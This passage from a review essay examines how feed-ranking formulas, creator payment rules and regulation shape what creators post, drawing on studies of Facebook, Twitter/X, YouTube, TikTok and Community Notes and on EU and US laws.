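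The clearest comparison between platforms comes from the United States, where Kevin Reuning and colleagues studied more than a thousand local party organisations. In the first half of 2019, local Republican parties' Facebook posts got about twice as many shares in total as local Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more often. The rise in Republican shares occurred only on Facebook, so national news alone is unlikely to explain it. Reuning cautions in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that nobody can identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. The study also measured only how widely posts were shared, not whether the parties changed what they posted.

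Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the press reports by saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, because some had been growing for decades. This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarization, but not to the narrower complaint that the 2018 formula rewarded parties and publishers for being more negative.

### Taking anger out of the formula

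*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how Facebook changed the weight of the "angry" reaction in its ranking formula. The reaction was worth five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half earlier in 2020. In September 2020, Facebook cut it to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two. The company's data scientists had found by 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but managers had rejected earlier proposals to treat emotions differently.

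After the angry reaction's weight was cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were just as active as before. But the angry reaction was probably never the main reward for divisive posts. According to a 2020 document, people clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, against one for a like, angry reactions would have contributed only about 2.1 billion points a week, ignoring the adjustment for closeness. An infuriating post could earn far more from comments and reshares than from angry reactions.

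In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the extra credit that civic and health posts got if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on them. Staff proposed extending this to other topics. Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it significantly reduced interaction, according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team.

None of these results shows what creators did next. Poland's far-right Confederation party, whose posts generally did well on Facebook, told The Washington Post in 2021 that it had not noticed much difference. The evidence of small-scale adaptation is firmer. Before the 2020 revision, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

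Facebook later reduced the reach of news and politics in general. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) document the fall with 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations. This confirms the first step in the creator models, that ranking can change a whole industry's exposure, but not the second, that creators change what they produce in response.

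### Learning from likes

The second step requires creators to respond to rewards. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this with the complete tweet histories of 7,331 Twitter users, 12.7 million tweets in all. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force. The researchers used a classifier to identify tweets that expressed moral outrage, then compared the likes and shares those tweets received on one day with how much outrage the same user expressed the next day.

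When feedback on outraged tweets doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage the following day. If outrage made up 10% of someone's tweets, it would rise to about 10.3% at most. This effect is small, though repeated rewards could add up. It was larger for people with a shorter history on Twitter, possibly because experienced users had already learned what their followers like.

A two-day scandal could produce the same pattern without any learning, because posts about it would attract likes on the first day and the scandal would provoke more outrage on the second. Brady and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for events on particular days, but that adjustment works less well for a controversy that matters only to some users than for news that affects everyone.

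In two experiments with 120 people each, participants joined a simulated Twitter network and chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, the odds that participants chose it rose by about 10% with each choice. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. The researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments do not show how much people care about likes in ordinary life.

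Politicians seem to learn in a similar way. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2023) analysed all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found that incivility rose by 23% in a decade. After an uncivil tweet did well, its author's next tweets were more likely to be uncivil. The Psychologist reports that the team found no similar rise in speeches on the floor of the House of Representatives, which suggests that the change on Twitter didn't simply reflect nastier politics overall. The comparison is imperfect because the House has rules of decorum.

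Politicians may respond differently depending on whether they are in government or opposition. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (Formentin, 2025) fitted a simple model to 1.5 million tweets from 2021 by members of parliament in Britain, Spain and Greece. Opposition members reacted more to engagement with their negative messages, and government members to engagement with their positive ones. The same ranking rule could therefore change what the two groups post in different ways.

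In all these studies the reward came from likes and shares, and none varied the ranking rule. They support the link between feedback and later posts, but did not test the link between ranking and feedback. That link is easier to accept, since a post that more people see can collect more likes.

### Paying for longer videos

Payment rules make better natural experiments because platforms often set sharp thresholds. YouTube used to allow one ad break in videos under ten minutes and any number in longer ones. Few creators knew this until November 2015, when a new tool made the rule obvious. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) uses this change in awareness to study more than 15,000 German channels and over a million videos.

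She compared channels that began to make more long videos with channels that did not. Since creators who care most about money might differ in other ways, she used the typical length of each channel's videos before the change to predict which channels would cross the threshold. A channel whose videos lasted nine minutes could cross it much more easily than one whose videos lasted three.

Being able to show more advertisements roughly halved the probability that a creator made mainstream content, reducing it by about 20 percentage points. Kerkhof explains this with an extension of Hotelling's model in which sellers can set prices. These sellers move apart instead of crowding together, so that customers are less likely to leave for a cheaper rival. For videos, advertisements take the place of prices. If many channels cover the same topic, viewers can easily switch to one with fewer advertisements,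 so a creator who wants to show more of them does better in a niche.

The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had the most to gain. Videos with more ad breaks got more views but relatively fewer likes, so greater variety did not clearly mean better videos. Kerkhof's method assumes that video length did not directly affect the choice of topic, though it could have, because some subjects fill ten minutes more easily than others.

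An earlier study by Sun and Zhu found the opposite on a Chinese blogging platform, where sharing advertising revenue led bloggers to write more about popular topics. Kerkhof argues that the results are compatible because the blog advertisements did not interrupt readers, so bloggers could pursue the largest audience without worrying that advertisements would drive readers to competitors. If she is right, paying creators from advertising can make content more alike or more varied, depending on how much the advertisements annoy people.

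TikTok creators also appear to have made more long videos after May 2023, when the platform began paying eligible creators in the United States and other countries for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compares random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the change. The number of long videos rose from 39 to 103, far more than chance would produce, but there was no comparison group, and long videos might have been spreading anyway. The proportion of conspiracy videos, which the scheme did not specifically reward, remained stable.

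### Payouts on X and mass-produced video

X has tied creators' income more closely to its ranked feed. According to its *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest*, X has more than doubled the money it shares with creators and now pays them for views in premium subscribers' home feeds.

The easiest response is to copy. The Desk (2026) reported in August that X was revising its creator payment scheme after photographers and video makers complained that large accounts were reposting their work for money. X had already cut payments for clickbait, and Nikita Bier, then its head of product, proposed a permanent deduction for accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post (quoted in Social Media Today). X also suspended payments for 90 days to people who posted AI-generated footage of conflicts without saying so, according to TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem*.

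These measures show that X's managers believed its payments were attracting such posts. They don't show how many there were or whether the penalties reduced them. Bier also promised that X would not limit the reach of the posts it refused to pay for. In the creator models, withholding payment but not reach would discourage people who want income and have no effect on those who want attention.

AI further reduces the effort needed to copy videos and produce them in bulk. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that this effort used to keep most people from making videos, which did some of the platform's selection at no cost to the platform. Its simulation of a free video platform varies only how much people produce. At the past level of production, the platform is stable for a year. When AI multiplies production, users and advertising revenue decline while the platform's costs grow. The rules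 for how users, creators and revenue respond are illustrative, so the simulation does not estimate how much AI content real feeds contain or how soon such a decline might begin.

Human creators' income depends less on the number of AI videos than on how many views those videos get. In 2020, TikTok set up a $200 million fund for US creators and divided it by share of views. If AI videos took 30% of the views in such a scheme, other creators would share the remaining $140 million. If the recommender kept the AI videos out of people's feeds, they would take almost none of the money, however many there were. The harm to human creators therefore depends on ranking as well as on what AI videos cost to make.

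### Ranking as selection

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, generalises from the link between rewards and later posts. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. Studies that measure only whether a feed persuades its readers will miss this change, just as small trials miss other equilibrium effects.

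Clementson uses this to explain how persuasive effects can be weak while the risks to the wider supply of information are serious. There is good evidence that the persuasive effects are weak, including the Meta experiments and Garrett's *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026). Garrett combined two large panel surveys with browsing records and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

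Garrett's result is also a problem for the second half. If ranking had filled these platforms with persuasive falsehoods, their heaviest users should have become worse at spotting falsehoods. A large effect on the wider supply would have to work in some other way. It might reach people who are not on the platform, as when a party repeats on television the attacks that did well on Facebook. Or it might change what politicians offer voters, as the European parties said it had, without changing what voters believe. The first possibility looks less likely, at least for tone, because the incivility that members of Congress learned on Twitter does not seem to have spread to the House floor.

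A change in who posts can also change what gets posted, even if no one learns to post differently. Suppose 500 accounts post only calm messages and 500 post only angry ones. If ranking attracts enough newcomers to increase the angry group by 5% a month while the calm group stays the same size, 76% of accounts will be angry after two years, though no account has changed its behaviour. Turnover is therefore an alternative to the learning explanation, but it counts against Clementson's argument only if people joined or left for reasons unrelated to ranking. Brady and colleagues followed the same users over time, so turnover cannot explain their result, but it could account for part of the rise in Congress.

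Audience demand is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When researchers hid toxic posts from people's feeds in a field experiment, daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and a combined measure of engagement on three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations (ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025)). If people respond more to toxic posts, creators who can see their likes will notice this under any ranking rule, including chronological order.

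Ranking can multiply the reward creators get for posting what viewers slightly prefer. In an invented example, 6% of viewers like an angry post and 5% like a calm one. If both reach 1,000 people, the angry post gets 60 likes and the calm one 50, an advantage of 20%. If an engagement ranking then shows the angry post to twice as many people, it gets 120 likes, an advantage of 140%. The creator now gets much stronger feedback in favour of angry posts, although viewers' tastes haven't changed.

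It is unknown how much of the supply comes from this multiplication and how much from demand. A useful test would compare what the same creators write on two platforms when only one changes its ranking, because they would face the same news on both and turnover would not affect the result. Reuning and colleagues made this kind of comparison for how often local parties' posts were shared. Comparing the tone of those posts in the same way would show whether the parties changed what they wrote.

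## Ranking rules meant to produce better outcomes

If creators respond to what a feed rewards, a platform can influence what they make by changing the reward. It can also rank posts by something other than engagement or let users choose the ranking, and governments can restrict what platforms do. Each of these remedies gives creators, users and platforms something new to adapt to.

### Why paying for better matches can fail

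*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that paying creators more when their content suits users better can leave minorities with nothing, even if the platform measures every match perfectly. The paper studies payment rules that are both merit-based and monotone. Under a merit-based rule, irrelevant items earn nothing, better matches earn at least as much as worse ones, and no creator gains when a rival improves. Under a monotone rule, the total payout never falls when a creator's match improves. Paying by views and paying by engagement both fit this description.

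In a simple example, 11 of 20 users like sports and the other nine each like a different niche topic. Ten creators can each cover one topic at no cost, and the platform pays 1 for a perfect match with a user whom nobody else serves. Under a monotone rule, the platform must pay at least 1 in total when several creators serve the same user. If all ten cover sports, they split at least 11, or at least 1.1 each, while a creator who switched to a niche topic would earn only 1. No creator switches, so the nine niche users get nothing they like. Doubling every payment would not help, because it would double the rewards for sports too.

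Yao and colleagues prove that in games of this form, the only equilibrium is for creators to crowd into the majority topic. When there are many creators and each user sees *K* items, welfare is at most about *K*/(*K* + 1) of the best possible level, which is half for one recommendation and 91% for ten. Creators did better in the earlier five-creator example because its one niche had enough fans to draw a creator away from the majority topic.

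Yao and colleagues propose giving up monotonicity. Under their backward rewarding mechanism, a creator's reward depends on their own score and the scores of creators ranked below them. In the simplest version, for a feed with one slot, the top creator earns the difference between their score and the runner-up's. A lone sports creator then earns 11, but if a second, equally good one joins, both earn nothing. The other nine creators therefore do better in the niches, where they earn 1 each, and all 20 users get what they like.

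For longer feeds, the platform can set the payments so that a creator's gain from switching always equals the change in total welfare. Every profitable switch then raises welfare, although creators may settle on an arrangement that isn't the best. The Shapley mediator described earlier belongs to the same family of rules.

The evidence for these rules comes from proofs and simulations. Real creators might object to losing their income because somebody else made equally good work. A large account that could afford to earn nothing from the copies could copy a small rival until the rival gave up. The rules also reward whatever raises the match score, so they don't discourage clickbait that the platform wrongly scores as high quality.

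### Drawing creators to neglected users

Platforms often know which users are poorly served, while creators do not. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with five creators and five users, one of whom has tastes midway between the others'. Ideally, each creator would serve a different user. But when simulated creators changed their content in small steps, two stayed near the middle user, and another stopped halfway between two outer users, who both got a poor match. Halving the reward for serving the middle user led creators to move out to the neglected users.

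Their general method gives each group of users a weight and updates it regularly:

new weight = old weight × exp(−α × average satisfaction)

If α is 0.5, a group with an average satisfaction of 0.2 gains about 35% in weight relative to a group at 0.8 in a single round. The platform can then pay creators more for views from groups with high weights, or consider more candidates for those groups' feeds so that more creators discover these groups.

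The team tested the second option for three weeks on a large short-video platform. An ordinary A/B test would have missed creators' responses, so the team divided both creators and users into test arms. Each arm contained 3% of users and 3% of creators, and users and creators could reach each other only within the same arm. The new rule raised likes per view by 1.13% and the number of topics each user watched by 0.71%. Likes rose by 0.43% in the five largest groups and by 1.36% in the smallest ones, though the results for groups in between were uneven.

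It is less clear that creators changed what they made. In the first week, the number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower than in the control arm, and in the third week it was 0.48% higher. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond. The researchers also don't report a comparison of the content that creators made in the two arms, so likes could have risen simply because the platform matched new videos to users differently.

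Strategic users might withhold likes to look neglected. The live version made this harder by comparing each group's likes per view with its own average over the previous two days. A group that had always liked few posts would therefore gain no weight, even if the reason was that its feed had always been poor.

### Exploration that keeps creators posting

Creators can also respond to a ranking rule by posting less. TikTok sometimes guarantees a creator a minimum number of views to encourage more posts, according to a comparison of feeds published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, model creators who always cover the same topic but choose how much to make. A creator's share of a user's attention is proportional to

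*x* × exp(β*w*)

where *x* is the number of posts, *w* is how well they suit the user, and β is how precisely the platform matches posts to users. A low β means more exploration.

In a simple case, two creators compete for 100 views from identical users, and each post costs as much to make as one view is worth. The table shows how the equilibrium changes as matching becomes more precise.

| Chance of showing a post by the better-matched creator, relative to one by the other | Posts by each creator | Better-matched creator's share of views |
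|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 16 | 80% |
| 9 times as high | 9 | 90% |

Precise matching gives users more of what they like, but creators then gain little by posting more. Yao and colleagues prove that, when users are all alike, more precise matching always raises user satisfaction and eventually reduces the total number of posts. Their simulations with many kinds of user show the same trade-off. They suggest matching least precisely for users who like many creators about equally, since those users lose the least from it.

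Their measure of welfare counts every extra post as a benefit, which makes sense only when content is scarce. If AI halved the cost of making a post in the example, each creator would make twice as many, but users would still watch only 100. Exploration would then mainly reward mass production. It could also push creators toward the same bland mix, as in Hron and colleagues' exposure game, but a model with fixed topics can't show this.

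### Ranking by values

A platform can also change what it ranks by without changing payments. For example, ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted more like them reduced anger but showed people less from the other political side. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let people choose which values they want their feed to express. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 values, as Epstein and colleagues did in their audit of X.

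OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. A post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight for that value. If a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and all other values to 0, a post rated 4 for caring and 0 for wealth scores 4. It ranks above a post rated 5 for caring and 4 for wealth, which scores 3.

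In two experiments, participants saw posts from their own X feeds in two unlabelled rankings side by side, X's and the value-based one, and had to say which was which. Guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, 141 people judged feeds ranked by one value that mattered to them, and they were right 76% of the time. The rate was 90% for caring and 47% for respect. In the second, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value. Those who changed one weight were right 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who changed several.

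When participants could adjust all 19 values, the order of their feeds had almost no correlation with X's (0.06, where 1 means identical order). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see, but shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. Each participant used the system only once, so the experiments don't show whether people would keep using it or be better off if they did.

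Creators could exploit such a system by writing posts to suit the classifier. If many users favoured caring, for instance, an advertiser could add a few warm sentences to a sales pitch. The experiments could not detect this because they used posts that had already been written. Value-based ranking could also narrow feeds, since someone who sets tradition to −1 may rarely see a traditional view. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user's feed can differ from the rest of the population's on any one value.

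### Ranking by approval across divides

Another of their suggestions is bridging-based ranking, which favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a version called max-min agreement, which scores an item by its approval in the group that likes it least. If 90% of the left and 20% of the right approve of a post, it scores 20%. A post with 55% and 50% approval scores 50% and ranks higher, even though, if the groups are equal in size, slightly fewer people approve of it. Creators can't improve their scores by pleasing their own side more, so attacking the other side no longer helps them.

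The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that X's core model predicts a user's rating of a note as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

where *μ* is the overall average and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user tends to be. The last term captures viewpoint. The model learns from past ratings where each user (*f*ᵤ) and note (*f*ₙ) lies on a single scale, and the term is positive when they are on the same side. The remaining number, *i*ₙ, measures support for the note that viewpoint does not explain. X normally shows a note only if *i*ₙ exceeds 0.40, so a note that only one side likes will usually fail, however many people on that side support it.

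Few notes meet this standard. Of the 1.85 million written by January 2025, 7.9% counted as helpful and 88% still needed more ratings. Readers therefore never see most notes, which may include many accurate ones. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

Extra votes from one side have little effect under bridging, but Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated raters could fake agreement between the sides. X has since added protections. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which a coordinated group of about 20% of raters could also suppress all the helpful notes with a particular slant without affecting the others.

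Bridging can narrow a feed in a different way from personalization. It can rank a cute animal video that offends nobody above a minority's complaint that is true and important but unpopular with everyone else. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) examines a requirement that every large enough group with shared opinions have some representation among the comments a platform highlights. If the platform highlights ten comments, meeting this requirement can cut their score for approval across groups to a tenth of the best possible level.

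A similar conflict arises in voting. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dong and colleagues that if a rule guarantees some percentage of the best possible bridging, by one measure, and some percentage of the best possible representation, the two cannot add up to more than 100%. A rule that always achieves 70% of one can therefore guarantee at most 30% of the other. Both results describe worst cases, and an ordinary feed may allow much more of both goals.

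Evidence from real feeds is limited. Stray and colleagues' six-month trial included two rankers that promoted bridging posts without demoting hostile ones. Neither had a significant effect on polarization on its own, and the one based on predicted approval from both parties reduced time on X. Neither ranker measured real approval from both sides, so creators could learn to write posts that a model classifies as bridging but readers do not.

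### Letting users choose

If people disagree about what a good feed is, a platform can let each user choose their own. Bluesky lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have designed, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help them build their own. On Mastodon, users choose a server with its own rules for moderation and curation.

Many people may not change their feed even when they can. About 24% of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the chronological feed before it began, while 46% of Americans told YouGov they preferred a chronological feed. The two samples are quite different, but the gap is consistent with many people staying with the default.

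Low uptake also limits how much a choice of feeds can change creators' incentives. In the invented example about field experiments, hostile posts remained more profitable until a third of users had the new ranking rule. If most people keep the default feed, creators will keep writing for it, and users of other feeds will have to choose from those posts. If many feeds were popular, a trick that worked on only one of them would be worth less.

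Users also have little information for choosing a feed. Car buyers can look up crash-test results, but nobody outside the platforms can collect comparable data on feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's comparison. It proposes standard labels, called Feed Cards, that would show where a feed's posts come from, what information the ranking uses and what it is designed to maximize.

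Explicit feedback, such as a "not interested" button, gives users some control without a new feed. It can help people whose clicks differ from what they would want on reflection, as in Shirali's model. X gives this signal heavy weight. By Mick's reading of the December 2026 code, a 1% predicted chance that a user will press "not interested" cancels out a 79% chance that they will like the post. That makes the button useful, but it also gives organised groups a reason to press it on their opponents' posts, the reverse of readers' campaigns to boost niche books. Because X makes a separate prediction for each user, the posts would probably lose the most reach among people with histories similar to those of the group's members, and these people might not have seen many of the posts anyway.

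### European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Platforms can still make a profiled feed the default. If few people switch, creators have little reason to change their behaviour.

Platforms can also make a feed without profiling inconvenient to use. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Guess and colleagues' experiment provides the closest evidence on how this option affects the people who use it. A chronological feed greatly reduced the time they spent on Facebook and Instagram but increased their exposure to untrustworthy sources.

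The same law requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their systems create. The European Commission, which enforces the law, has used this requirement to challenge TikTok's design. In February 2026 it provisionally found that features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The "autopilot mode" resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

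On 6 November 2026, the Commission added a provisional finding about "rabbit holes". The Commission objects to TikTok repeatedly recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image because of what a user watched before. Like Firullo's idea of a cursed equilibrium, the finding is about the sequence of videos, each of which may be harmless alone. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) sets out the legal basis. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

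A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of global annual turnover, which would make some kinds of engagement less profitable. TikTok might respond by limiting how many similar videos it shows in a row. A classifier would have to recognise each video's subject, and creators could try to disguise it. The limit could also interrupt people who find it helpful to hear other users describe their depression.

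These effects remain speculative because the findings are not final. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports five provisional findings against TikTok and no far-reaching consequences for the company so far.

### Limits for minors in the United States

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged California's law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a provision about hiding like counts but let most of the law stand. As passed, California's law applies only to users a platform knows are minors until January 2027, when platforms must start determining which users are minors. New York's law takes effect 180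 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

Because these laws change the default, they could affect many more people than an optional feed does. Creators with young audiences would depend less on recommendations and more on followers. They might also post more often, which chronological feeds reward. Some minors would probably claim to be adults to keep the ranked feed.

The field experiments on chronological feeds are a poor guide to these effects because they studied adults and changed feeds one user at a time. A state law would change the feeds of a teenager and most of their classmates together, so comparing teenagers in different states before and after the law took effect could reveal social effects that the experiments missed. This comparison would reveal less about creators, because most of them have audiences in many states.
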